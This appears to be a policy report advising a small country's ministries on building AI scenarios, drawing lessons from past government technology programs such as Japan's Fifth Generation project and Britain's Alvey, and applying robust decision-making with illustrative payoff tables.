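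In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, ran a one-day workshop that led to a set of scenarios. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five speeds of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, giving 30 possible scenarios. They chose five, favoring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. In two of the five, people keep control of superintelligent AI. They think this is highly unlikely but included it because some companies are aiming for it.

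| Set | Axes | Horizon | Likelihoods | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science (2026 set) | Six uncertainties, scored 1 to 5 | 2030, with notes to 2040 | No | British policy; highly capable AI that few people use |
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Pace of AI progress, measured on nine abilities | Mid-2030 | No, but they report what their experts expect | Effects on jobs, security and politics |
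| Winter-Levy and colleagues (Carnegie) | Speed of progress; frontier gap | Open | No | Separate axes for safety, adoption and jobs |
| CFG | Speed and concentration of AI development, with nine yes-or-no parameters behind them | Year by year, into the early 2030s | Considered and rejected | Most effects on particular sectors; powerful open models that do no large-scale harm |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota (CIGI) | Capability; human control; number of leading developers | 2030 | No, but they call a stall unlikely | Speed of adoption; most of the milder futures |

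The invented country could not use any of these sets unchanged. Carnegie's set has the axis that matters most to a buyer of foreign models, but none for jobs. CFG treats job losses as a consequence of its other parameters, which makes sense in a study of the race between developers but does not help a finance ministry whose tax revenue depends on foreign clients.

### Whether to attach probabilities

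None of the five sets gives each scenario a probability. The Government Office for Science thinks neither more data nor calculation can resolve this kind of uncertainty. CFG wanted readers to study the decisions that lead to each future instead of asking which one is most likely.

The best argument against assigning probabilities to scenarios is that none is likely to come true exactly as written. The British office expects the real future to mix elements of all five of its scenarios, so the chance of any one happening in full is close to zero, and five percentages could not sensibly add up to 100. Every added detail makes a scenario less likely, though often more convincing. Busy officials might also ignore scenarios with low probabilities, which are often the ones their government has not prepared for.

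However, spending decisions imply probabilities even if nobody writes them down. For example, the $30 million backup described earlier is worth buying only if the yearly chance of the $2 billion loss is above 1.5 percent. A minister who turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower. If the scenario writers give no probabilities, each reader will privately assume their own, which nobody can challenge. The writers also judge likelihood whenever they delete a combination as implausible.

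Cass-Beggs and da Mota base their main argument on a rough probability, saying that even a 5 percent chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. That is a persuasive case for planning, which costs little, but it does not settle how much to spend, because a government that believed the chance was 50 percent should spend far more than one that believed it was 5 percent. The OECD's experts also gave some guidance that a ministry with little time would want. They expected AI in 2030 to match the trajectories in which progress slows or continues, though all of them thought a much wider range plausible.

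A ministry can ask its advisers for the probability of specific events rather than of whole scenarios, such as foreign customers losing access to a leading American model for more than 30 days before the end of 2028. Officials can later check whether the event happened and learn whose estimates to trust. They need to settle a disagreement only when it affects the decision. In the backup example, the two advisers' estimates were so far apart that they disagreed about buying the backup. If they had put the yearly chance at 1 in 10 and 1 in 30, both would have bought it.

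### How scenario sets go wrong

British officials deliberately left good futures out of their 2023 set because most of the experts they consulted thought AI would go well only if governments acted, and the scenarios excluded government action. But using only bad futures hides the cost of caution. Suppose the invented country considers banning AI from hospital notes for five years. In every bad future, the ban might prevent some harm. Its full cost, about $750 million in doctors' time, appears only in a future where the tool works well and safely. The office added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture.

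In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that laws, costs or habits might keep adoption low even if AI is highly capable, but none of its scenarios describes that future, which is roughly the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A government using only these scenarios would never test a retraining program timed for mass job losses in 2030 against a future in which capable AI arrives on schedule but employers take until 2040 to use it.

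Users can narrow a good set of scenarios too far. Britain's health department kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, reasoning that advanced AI would exist in any case and that the open question was how the health system would use it. But a plan to train fewer radiologists, for example, would then go untested against the two scenarios in which AI is less capable.

The rules for discarding combinations can also rest on forecasts that turn out to be wrong. CFG dropped every future in which rivalry between the United States and China escalates before AI can make AI research three times as fast, reasoning that governments would probably not make AI a national security priority until then. This rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The reasoning already looks doubtful, because Washington issued its June 2026 export order on security grounds, and months later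 METR still estimated Anthropic's speed-up at only about twofold. The rule may yet hold, since CFG's definition of escalation requires more than an export order, such as state projects worth over $10 billion.

The four rules that CFG describes would still leave 210 combinations, so most of the reduction to about ten depended on its staff's judgment about which futures deserved attention. For example, they left out a future with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, though they called it plausible. That future is one of the most important for a country whose backup is an open-weight model.

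Low-end scenarios go out of date fastest, because AI keeps passing the level where they assume it will stop. Hobbs and colleagues measure progress partly by the longest task, measured in human working time, that AI completes at least half the time. If progress stalls, they expect AI to reach four hours on software tasks in 2030. The Government Office for Science cites a METR measurement of about 12 hours in February 2026, the month their OECD paper came out. In CFG's Plateau scenario, written in 2025, progress has flattened by late 2026, but METR found it speeding up at that time.

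Slow Burn already has a similar problem. In that scenario, AI is still limited at producing novel insights in 2030. The month before the office published it, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about which computing tasks are hard even to solve approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

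The office could reply that computers can check proofs, and that AI in the Slow Burn scenario already outperforms experts in fields where automatic checking is possible. That is fair, but the sentence about novel insights then needs to exclude those fields. The rest of the scenario could still happen, including cautious employers, weak growth and a slowdown after 2028.

Discarding a low-end scenario because of one false sentence would leave the ministry planning only for fast futures. It is better to rewrite the scenario so that AI stops at the level it has reached on the day of writing. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect that AI frozen at its 2026 level would still transform economies for years as companies found uses for it.

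### Whether scenario exercises change decisions

There is little evidence that scenario exercises change decisions, and most of it comes from the people who run them. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its 2023 scenarios widely to test policies and regularly ask for them. This shows demand, but the office gives no example of a policy that changed. In its fullest account, health department staff adapted the three scenarios and refined them through interviews with clinicians, regulators and outside experts. The office does not say whether this work affected any decisions. The OECD's trajectories informed the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the OECD's summary of *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, but that report is another analysis rather than a policy decision.

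The manager of Norway's wealth fund still advised against selling after running the stress test described earlier. The exercise failed if judged only by the number of decisions it changed, but it gave the finance ministry a specific loss to accept or refuse, which is arguably what an exercise should do.

Better evidence is hard to get because nobody can observe what a department would have decided without the exercise. CFG also cites a literature review by Neels, who found that foresight work on technology still has no standard methods, so a success in one place is a poor guide to the next. A ministry can run a crude test by asking participants to write down what they would decide, once before the exercise and again afterwards. The comparison cannot prove that the later decisions are better, but unchanged answers would suggest that the exercise had little effect on decisions.

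This evidence is too thin to justify delaying a decision with a fixed date, but it is probably enough to justify a small exercise. Two officials working for five weeks and 30 people taking part for one day would use 80 working days, which would cost $32,000 at an illustrative rate of $400 a day.

### A procedure for a small ministry

A set of scenarios can become outdated before it is finished, so speed matters. CFG spent eight months on its scenarios and had to revise them as new Chinese models appeared. Britain published its first set in April 2025, about a year and a half after the summit officials had written it for. A small ministry can work faster by borrowing from both sets.

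**Week 1.** Two officials list the decisions that fall due in the next two years. In the invented country these include the 2027 application for a grid connection, the cyber agency's choice of model and the retraining budget. The officials go through the uncertainties in the published sets and keep only those that would change one of these decisions. Suppose they keep three:

- AI improves little after 2026, or it improves fast.
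- Good models are easy to get, or the American government withholds the best ones.
- Employers at home and abroad adopt AI slowly, use it to replace staff, or use it to expand.

They write each outcome as a statement that someone could check in 2030, as CFG did.

**Week 2.** These outcomes give 12 combinations (2 × 2 × 3). The officials strike out only the ones that nobody can explain, and they record the reason beside each, so that their successors can see whether it held up. Then a few colleagues vote for the five most different futures. At least one has to be good, one has to start from AI as it is today, and one has to combine capable AI with slow adoption. The set might look like this:

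| Scenario | AI after 2026 | Best models | Employers | What comes under pressure first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill | Improves little | Easy to get | Adopt slowly | The pension reserve, as investors sell AI shares |
| Slow Offices | Improves fast | Easy to get | Adopt slowly | The new data center and the retraining budget, both years early |
| Lost Clients | Improves fast | Easy to get | Replace staff | Taxes from office work for foreign clients |
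| Shut Out | Improves fast | Withheld | Replace staff | The cyber agency, and the same taxes |
| Good Years | Improves fast | Easy to get | Expand | The grid connection, which may be too small |

In week 3, the officials write one page on each scenario. They can take the description of AI's abilities from the British report, which has an annex for this purpose, and check it against the newest models. The rest of the page covers the country's own hospitals, banks and exporters, because no published set of scenarios does.

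In week 4, the invented country's ministry holds a one-day workshop like CIGI's, which brought together about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry who had received a background paper beforehand. The ministry should also invite a hospital manager, a union official and the head of a bookkeeping firm with foreign clients. Everyone writes down their decisions at the start. Small groups then take one scenario each and work out what the ministry would wish it had done in 2027. At the end, everyone decides again.

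In week 5, the officials correct the scenarios and attach to each a short list of the sentences most likely to become false. One named person checks the lists every six months. If AI passes the level assumed in the Standstill scenario, that person raises the assumed level instead of dropping the scenario.

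## What earlier technology booms cost governments and what they gained

Once a ministry has its scenarios, it has to estimate what each policy would cost or gain in each one. No small country has yet seen the final results of a long-term investment in advanced AI, so the best available evidence comes from earlier technologies that governments invested in too eagerly or too late.

### The hype cycle and its tests

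Many officials already have a rough theory of technology booms, often taken from the hype cycle, a chart that the American consultancy Gartner first published in 1995. In the chart, expectations of a technology climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment" as early projects fail, then recover slowly until the technology reaches a "plateau of productivity". *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a paper on an earlier wave of AI, treats this shape as the sum of two curves, a short burst of excitement and a slower S-shaped rise in the technology's maturity.

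*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) says the chart could help companies decide when to adopt a technology. A finance minister might conclude that the government should let others buy at the peak and wait to buy in the trough, since the chart shows recovery coming next.

New technologies often don't follow Gartner's hype cycle, a curve that runs from excitement through despondency to wide use. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), an article by the investor Michael Mullany in Machine Learning Times, reviewed every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the curve (quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). The Economist extended his work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle. Many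 others come into wide use without a crash. Of those that do crash, six in ten never recover.

Together, these estimates imply that out of every 100 technologies, about 50 fall into the trough at some point, and of those, 20 climb out and 30 do not.

One study, Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen's *Picking the ICT technology winners*, seems to disagree. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) reports that the study analysed 151 technologies and found that most pass through all five stages. However, the study's own abstract describes indexes for ranking the technologies on Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017, which is different from following each one to its end. Ten years is also a short time for a full cycle.

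All of these tests use Gartner's own charts, on which its analysts decide where each technology belongs. That should favor the curve, so the many technologies that don't fit it are hard to explain away. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also found inconsistencies in Gartner's databases. They prefer to look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within standard models of a product's life cycle. A few technologies do fit. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) shows a hype-like curve in research on organic light-emitting displays, although its literature review found few other confirmations. Even Gartner accepts, in *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, that some technologies never leave the trough.

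Mullany thinks the curve is popular because people misremember: they recall that the technologies they use today were once oversold, and forget the ones that vanished. A collapse in enthusiasm therefore gives planners little evidence about whether a technology will come back.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, began planning a new kind of computer in 1979. A committee and its subcommittee held well over a hundred meetings before settling on a design in which about a thousand processors would work in parallel to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The project to build it, called the Fifth Generation, started in 1982.

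Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent about 54 billion yen on the Fifth Generation Computer project over eleven years. That was worth $417 million, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, or about $3.50 for each of Japan's roughly 120 million inhabitants. About 8 billion yen went to three years of basic research, 22 billion to four years of building subsystems, 21 billion to the next three years, and nearly 4 billion to an extra year for evaluation and improvement. These budgets come from a Japanese computer scientist's account, relayed by Kahaner (1993) in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*.

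The engineers built the world's fastest machines for this kind of computing, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, which Japan's computing society runs. One model had 512 processors. But much of the software ran properly only on the project's own machines, so the government paid for two more years of work to move it to ordinary Unix computers.

Officials knew the goals were risky, so they planned three stages and argued over the budget with the finance ministry every year. By 1986 they also had reason to doubt demand. Japanese companies were trying out expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, but the project's partners did not expect these systems to spread much further without better development techniques.

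The project already had the staged structure that people usually recommend after a failure, and it still ran a year over. In Kahaner's account, the stages followed the engineering work, from basic technology to subsystems to a full prototype. None depended on whether ordinary computers, which were improving quickly, would soon do the same job. Reviewing that question at the end of the second stage, with about 24 billion yen still unspent, could have led the project to move its software to Unix several years earlier.

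Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics have judged the Fifth Generation project by the wrong standard, because MITI wanted to pay for basic research that would benefit other countries, not to raise Japan's competitiveness. The planning record largely supports them. As early as 1979, officials were discussing a move from catching up with foreign industry to contributing to world science. Their defense also implies that much of the gain went abroad. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks the project's main effect outside Japan was to change how governments organize research.

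### The British and European replies

Other governments saw the project as a commercial threat. Announcing the British response in the House of Lords in April 1983, Lord Trefgarne said Japan's initiative made an appropriate reply necessary. When a peer asked how much Japan was spending, the minister had no reliable figures beyond those in the report that had proposed the program, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament.

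Britain was also reversing an earlier decision. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of AI research for the country's science funding council, and most British universities then lost their funding for it. Ten years later Britain made "intelligent knowledge based systems" one of the four priorities of its new program, named Alvey after the chairman of the committee that designed it.

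The Alvey program was to cost £350 million over five years. The government would pay £200 million of this, covering all £50 million of the university work and half of the £300 million of work done by companies. The committee had wanted the state to pay 90 percent of some industrial projects. Ministers refused because they feared that companies with so little at stake would do research for its own sake, and this saved about £34 million. They also made the money depend on industry paying its share and on technical progress. Opposition peers complained that the government had taken eight months to reply to the committee. The program moved fast once it started, and by July 1985 it had allocated £133 million to 192 projects, according to Hansard (1985).

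*The Impact of Policies to Support Collaboration*, by Cunningham and Gök, summarizes the independent 1991 evaluation of Britain's Alvey program. The benefits exceeded the costs for most academic teams and about three-quarters of the industrial ones, and the program strengthened the country's computing research community. But the evaluators concluded that such support was "necessary but insufficient" to make a whole industry more competitive. Oakley, who ran the program until 1987, agrees in *Look Back in Alvey*. He credits it with a pool of highly skilled technologists but few successful products, and he blames high interest rates, among other things, for discouraging follow-on investment. As the former director, he had a reason to blame outside causes, but the evaluators also found that skills shortages needed separate action.

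The European Community's larger program, ESPRIT, was to cost 1,500 million ECU (the unit that preceded the euro) over its first five years, half of it from Community funds, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1984). The second phase came to $4 billion, with companies again promising to match the public money, according to The Scientist. Years later, the European Court of Auditors found that ESPRIT had failed to make European electronics competitive. Europe bought 34 percent of the world's integrated circuits but supplied only 9 percent, Tech Monitor reported. The European Commission, however, concluded that the program had broadly achieved its primary aim of getting companies to work together, according to CORDIS, the Commission's research information service. The two institutions used different tests of success, and a ministry can avoid this argument only by choosing its test before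 it spends the money.

More stages would probably have made ESPRIT worse. The auditors also found it too slow in both design and execution, and every extra review would have taken more time.

A program design that works in one country can fail in another. In the mid-1970s, Japanese companies worked together on advanced chips in a government-backed project that is widely considered a success. South Korea copied Japan's collaborative programs 15 to 20 years later, but its versions failed, according to research that Cunningham and Gök describe. Korea's big conglomerates made overlapping products, so they had little reason to share what they knew, and they mistrusted the government.

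### The metaverse and green hydrogen

South Korea became enthusiastic about the metaverse, a shared virtual world that people visit as avatars, during the pandemic. In October 2021, Seoul's city government adopted a plan to move public services into one by 2026. It tested the first services on about 3,200 people in August 2022, according to Lim, in *Seoul City Opens Phase 1 Service Test of 'Metaverse Seoul'*. The platform opened in January 2023, and by September 2024 the city was preparing to close it on October 16, Bizhankook reported. Private companies were also giving up. SK Telecom launched its Ifland platform in July 2021, near the peak of the boom, and later withdrew it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Metaverse hype fizzles out as Korean tech giants pull plug* (2024).

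It is unclear how much the city spent. The World Economic Forum puts the city's commitment at $180 million. That is close to the 224 billion won (about $187 million) that the national government announced in 2022 for its whole metaverse strategy, so the city probably spent far less.

Working in phases let Seoul stop two years early, before most of the plan had been carried out. The trial was the weak part because its testers included people who already used the city's online tutoring service and members of its technology expert group. It could show that the software worked, but not that ordinary residents wanted it. The national program was slower to change. In March 2025, five months after Seoul's closing date, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Announcement of selection of management company for “Virtual Convergence World Fund”* (2025) invited investment firms to run a new metaverse fund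 of about 40 billion won. Unlike a closed app, a fund at least leaves something to sell, because it owns shares in companies that can switch to other products.

Britain set a hydrogen production target well above its government's own estimate of demand. Its 2021 strategy aimed for 5 gigawatts of low-carbon production capacity by 2030, which officials expected to supply 42 terawatt-hours of hydrogen a year. The government doubled the target a year later, although its official analysis put 2030 demand at 38 terawatt-hours at most, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Recalibrating UK hydrogen towards a demand-led, systems-based approach*. At the same rate, 10 gigawatts would have produced more than twice that amount. Argus Media (2026) reported that a revised strategy, due in autumn 2025, had slipped into 2026.

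Germany's economy ministry said it would replace its 10-gigawatt hydrogen target for 2030 with something more flexible. Clean Energy Wire reported that 14 of 20 projects due to start running within the year had not begun construction. France lowered its 2030 target from 6.5 to 4.5 gigawatts, according to Lardizabal's *France adjusts its green hydrogen strategy* (2025), though the IEA's *Update of National Hydrogen Strategy* (2025) gives the new figure as 4.

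These reversals cost treasuries less than the headlines suggest, because setting a target doesn't spend money. France cut its wider target but still confirmed €4 billion of support for one gigawatt. Italy moved more than €600 million from hydrogen to biomethane. The larger losses may fall on companies that hired staff and designed plants because of the targets. Governments could have waited to raise each target until buyers had signed contracts for the previous amount. They would have lost little by waiting, since plants without customers would not have run anyway.

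### The cost of adopting late or thinly

Most of these cases involve governments that did too much. The losses from doing too little are harder to see because they leave no failed program to examine, but they show up in countries' economic histories.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how 15 technologies spread through 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer inventions spread faster. Comin and Hobijn attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption.

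Comin and Martí Mestieri later distinguished between when a technology arrives in a country and how much people there use it. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones on arrival but falling further behind on use, and in their model the growing gap in use accounts for why income gaps widened during the twentieth century. A country can get a technology early and still gain little, as a ministry can if it buys AI licenses that its staff rarely use.

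Rich countries can afford more telephones and computers, so some of the link runs from income to adoption, and the estimates depend on a model that tries to separate this from the effect of adoption on income. The 45-year figure is also not a forecast for AI, which reached most countries within months of its release. The distinction between a technology's arrival and its use is the more useful finding here.

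Some governments gained a lot by moving early. Winter-Levy and his colleagues argue that Taiwan is better off for having invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and China for having built up electric vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s. They add that countries that wait for complete clarity may act too late.

Taiwan is the better model for a small country, and it invested in steps. In 1976 a state laboratory licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA and sent engineers there to learn it. The laboratory spun off a chip company, UMC, in 1980. The government waited until 1987 to provide nearly half the starting capital of TSMC, now the leading maker of advanced chips. The Dutch company Philips contributed more than a quarter. By then officials knew that local engineers could run a factory, and Philips's investment was a sign that an experienced company believed in the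 plan. If TSMC had failed, Taiwan would still have had the engineers and UMC.

China spent far more. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimates that the state gave its electric vehicle industry about $230 billion in support between 2009 and 2023, nearly half the annual GDP of the invented country in this report's examples. China also had the world's largest car market, which a country of 10 million people cannot create with subsidies.

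### How far the comparison with AI holds

These cases are a biased sample. People remember the Fifth Generation project because it disappointed, and Taiwan's chip industry because it succeeded far beyond what was planned. Programs that roughly paid for themselves get less attention. The successes are especially misleading because people who cite them as a reason for governments to make big bets rarely count the other countries that tried. Britain, for example, backed a chipmaker called Inmos while Taiwan was building its industry, and the government sold its stake in 1984.

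AI has gone through busts before. After the Lighthill report, AI research in Britain shrank for a decade. In the late 1980s, the market for specialized AI computers collapsed when cheaper general-purpose machines matched their performance, and expert systems disappointed many of the companies that had bought them. In both cases, funding fell after the technology had failed to meet expectations.

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026 while AI abilities were still rising, which makes the fall look more like the end of the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but internet use grew throughout. A government that cancelled its plans for online services because share prices fell would have badly misread the situation.

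Prices can still affect progress, though. Frontier developers need enormous sums for chips and electricity, so a long funding shortage could slow the next generation of models even if the current ones kept working. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that hospitals already rely on could also get more expensive if investors stopped covering losses. A bust would therefore make the invented country's Standstill scenario more likely, but it would not mean the scenario had arrived.

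Countries also have much more to lose by staying out of AI than the Korean or hydrogen cases suggest, at least in defense and exports. A city lost nothing by ignoring the metaverse, but a country that ignores AI still has to deal with foreign clients who replace its bookkeepers with AI and attackers who use AI to find security flaws.

The comparison does hold for investment, timing and adoption. A national data center built for demand that officials only hope for is in much the same position as Britain's second 5 gigawatts of hydrogen. Testing a government chatbot only on volunteers repeats Seoul's trial. But failed demand for other products is almost no evidence of how capable AI will be in 2030.

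### Estimating the entries in a payoff table

A payoff table has a row for each policy, a column for each scenario, and in each cell an estimate of what that policy would gain or lose in that scenario. The cases suggest several ways to make those estimates less arbitrary.

A failed investment costs what the government has spent by the date it can realistically stop, plus any cancellation fees, minus what it can sell or reuse. The announced budget is usually the wrong figure. Suppose the invented country plans a $1 billion data center (all figures here are illustrative). It could sign one contract in 2027 or proceed in three steps: $20 million for design and the grid application, $180 million for the building and power supply, and $800 million for chips. If demand failed to appear, it could recover $80 million from the building and $300 million from the chips if it had bought them. It would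 lose $620 million under the single contract, or $120 million if it had proceeded in steps and stopped before buying chips.

Investing in steps has a cost when the full investment would have been worthwhile. Suppose that ordering the chips last delays a computing center by a year and loses $150 million of benefits.

| | Demand arrives | Demand does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| One contract in 2027 | Gain of $900 million | Loss of $620 million |
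| Three steps | Gain of $750 million | Loss of $120 million |

The steps do better on average if the chance that demand fails to arrive is above 23 percent, because $150 million × 77 percent is about the same as $500 million × 23 percent. Officials who cannot agree on that chance may still agree on whether it is above 23 percent. The calculation also assumes that someone will stop the project if demand fails to arrive. If the government would carry on regardless, as MITI did, the steps would delay the project without saving money, and the loss in the last cell should be close to that of the single contract.

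The loss from late adoption is the yearly benefit multiplied by the years of delay. The loss from thin adoption is the yearly benefit multiplied by the share of people who don't use the tool and the number of years they go without it. The hospital model described earlier saves about $150 million a year when all 10,000 doctors use it. Introducing it two years late would lose $300 million. If it arrived on time but only a quarter of doctors used it for ten years, the loss would be more than $1.1 billion. Many ministries would put the first figure in the table and overlook the second, though training staff may be cheaper than buying early.

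Skills deserve a separate line, because they were the most durable result of Alvey and of Taiwan's early steps. If the invented country spends $50 million training 500 engineers at $100,000 each, it can count as recovered only the money spent on those who stay and find related work. Britain had to rebuild its AI research after the 1970s cuts, so a cell for "cancel the program" should include the cost of starting again.

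Planners weighing a risky investment need to know how many similar programs were attempted, including those that failed. If one national chip or model program in ten succeeds, a $200 million investment breaks even on average only if a success is worth at least $2 billion. Nobody has a reliable success rate for such programs, so planners should also try one in five and one in thirty, where a success would have to be worth $6 billion, and see whether their choice changes.

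Before filling in the table, the planner should also write down which results count as gains and who receives them. The Fifth Generation project, for example, might rate respectably for its contribution to world science and poorly for its effect on Japanese exports. A small country's finance ministry will usually care about exports, but its research ministry may not, and it is better to have that argument while drawing up the table than after the technology is obsolete.

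## Testing policies against the scenarios

Once the ministry has estimated what each policy would gain or lose in each scenario, it has to choose a policy without knowing which scenario will occur. Robust decision-making is the best-known method for this. Analysts run a proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and improve it until it does acceptably well in most of them.

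Robert Lempert and colleagues developed the method at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization where researchers had long argued about what imperfect models are good for. In April 1982, as a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands, skeptics at RAND challenged the colleagues who modeled combat on computers to predict how the war would go. The modelers declined, saying their models offered insight rather than predictions. Lempert's method uses such models specifically to look for ways a plan could go wrong.

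### The steps in order

Planners usually agree on a forecast first and then pick the best policy for it. If the experts can't agree on a forecast, that process stalls at the start. Robust decision-making begins with the policy instead:

1. The team lists its aims and how to measure them, the policies it could adopt, the uncertainties it does not control, and the relationships that link all three. Those relationships are the model, which can be a large simulation or a few spreadsheet formulas.
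2. It runs each policy through many futures. A future is one combination of values for the uncertainties, such as AI progress at 1.3 times the old pace, open-weight models a year behind the best ones, and 40 percent of hospital staff using AI.
3. It separates the futures in which a policy meets its aims from those in which it fails, and looks for the simplest description of the failures.
4. It compares the policies and revises the promising ones to deal with their failures.
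5. It runs the revised policies again, adding futures chosen to break them.

The third step can make an expert's task much easier. Helgeson's *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018) describes a simplified example based on Boston's reservoirs. The analysts wanted the reservoirs to meet demand in full in 95 percent of years, and they worked backwards to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the existing system would fall short. A climate scientist then had to judge only whether the future climate would be "too dry" or "wet enough". The drawback, as Helgeson points out, is that "too dry" covers both mild and severe shortages.

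The invented country's cyber agency could also work backwards. It would ask how far open-weight models could fall behind the best ones before its defenses failed, rather than how capable frontier models will be in 2030.

### Lima's water plan

In *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015) worked with staff at SEDAPAL, the water utility in Lima, Peru, to test its plan. Lima has about as many people as the invented country and gets about 6 millimeters of rain a year. SEDAPAL planned twelve large projects by 2040 at a cost of $2.3 billion, and was considering two more for $400 million. The plan relied on one projection of demand and on past river flows.

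The aim was to meet at least 90 percent of monthly demand 90 percent of the time. The team built 300 futures that combined different levels of demand and river flow. Yearly demand ranged from 730 million to 1,790 million cubic meters, compared with 855 million at the time, and flows ranged from 60 percent below past levels to 90 percent above them. Three projects faced legal or environmental obstacles, so the team tested every future with and without those projects, for a total of 600 cases.

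Without new projects, the system failed whenever demand passed about 920 million cubic meters, only 8 percent more than the city already used. The utility expected demand to reach 1,125 million by 2040. Building all the projects fixed many of these failures, but not those in the driest or highest-demand futures.

The team then looked for cheaper combinations. Ten of the fourteen projects worked as well as the full plan and cost 25 percent less, saving more than $600 million. Two of the dropped projects served northern Lima, where other projects already met demand. A third, a reservoir, reduced the city's supply in dry futures because it drew on the same river as a more effective treatment plant. If demand matched the utility's projection and the rivers kept their past flows, six projects costing $1.24 billion were enough.

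Three projects, together costing $794 million, appeared in all the most efficient combinations. The team called them "no-regret" projects and recommended starting them at once. The choice of later projects depended first on whether the two most useful of the difficult projects proved feasible, and then on demand and river flow. Without those two, the utility could meet its goal only if demand was lower than it expected or river flows were much higher. Kalra and colleagues therefore urged early work on the obstacles to the two projects.

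Nobody can check these results until 2040, and the people reporting the savings also did the analysis. The "no-regret" label applies only to the futures and projects they tested. They left out measures to reduce demand, and an inexpensive way to cut leaks might have made even the first three projects less urgent. Still, the utility learned that its plan was too expensive in some futures and inadequate in others, which a single forecast would not have shown.

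The work took about fifteen months, and the team could simulate Lima's rivers, reservoirs and treatment plants. Planners have nothing comparable for AI.

### Rules for choosing between policies

A ministry can discard some policies without any rule about risk. If one policy does at least as well as another in every scenario and better in at least one, the worse policy is dominated and nobody has a reason to choose it. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that researchers broadly agree on this step. They also explain that there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining policies, but no single best way.

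The four rules below are common. In the formulas, v(p, s) is the payoff of policy p in scenario s, and w(s) is the probability of that scenario.

| Rule | Formula | Policy to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | E(p) = sum over s of w(s) × v(p, s) | The one with the highest E(p) |
| Maximin | W(p) = lowest v(p, s) over all s | The one with the highest W(p) |
| Minimax regret | r(p, s) = [highest v(q, s) over all policies q] − v(p, s); M(p) = highest r(p, s) over all s | The one with the lowest M(p) |
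| Minimum standard | N(p) = number of scenarios in which v(p, s) is at least m | The one with the highest N(p) |

Expected value requires probabilities for the scenarios, but maximin and regret do not. Dominitz and Manski trace maximin to the statistician Abraham Wald, who compared decisions by their worst results. Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic and proposed regret in 1951. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in a scenario and what the best available policy would have achieved there.

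*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of research on policy choice, acknowledges that regret has no obvious everyday meaning. It suggests reading the largest regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay in compensation if they had to make up the difference whenever another policy would have done better.

Some analysts minimize average regret instead. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate study, uses both versions. Average regret always ranks policies in the same order as expected value with equal weights, because regret is measured against the best result in each scenario, which is the same for every policy.

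### A worked example

The invented country's ministry built five scenarios, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. They combine the Carnegie researchers' two variables, the speed of AI progress and the size of the frontier gap. The ministry is considering these policies:

- **National model:** the state pays for a general-purpose model of its own.
- **Adoption:** the state helps hospitals, offices and companies use AI.
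- **Leverage:** the state invests in the country's chip-equipment exports and bargains for access to frontier models.
- **Waiting:** the state does nothing new for five years.
- **Mix:** the state splits the budget between adoption and leverage.

The table gives each policy's net result over five years in billions of dollars, compared with the finance ministry's current forecast. All the figures are illustrative.

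| Policy | Fast progress, large gap | Fast progress, small gap | Slow progress, large gap | Slow progress, small gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National model | −6 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Leverage | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Waiting | −5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mix | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

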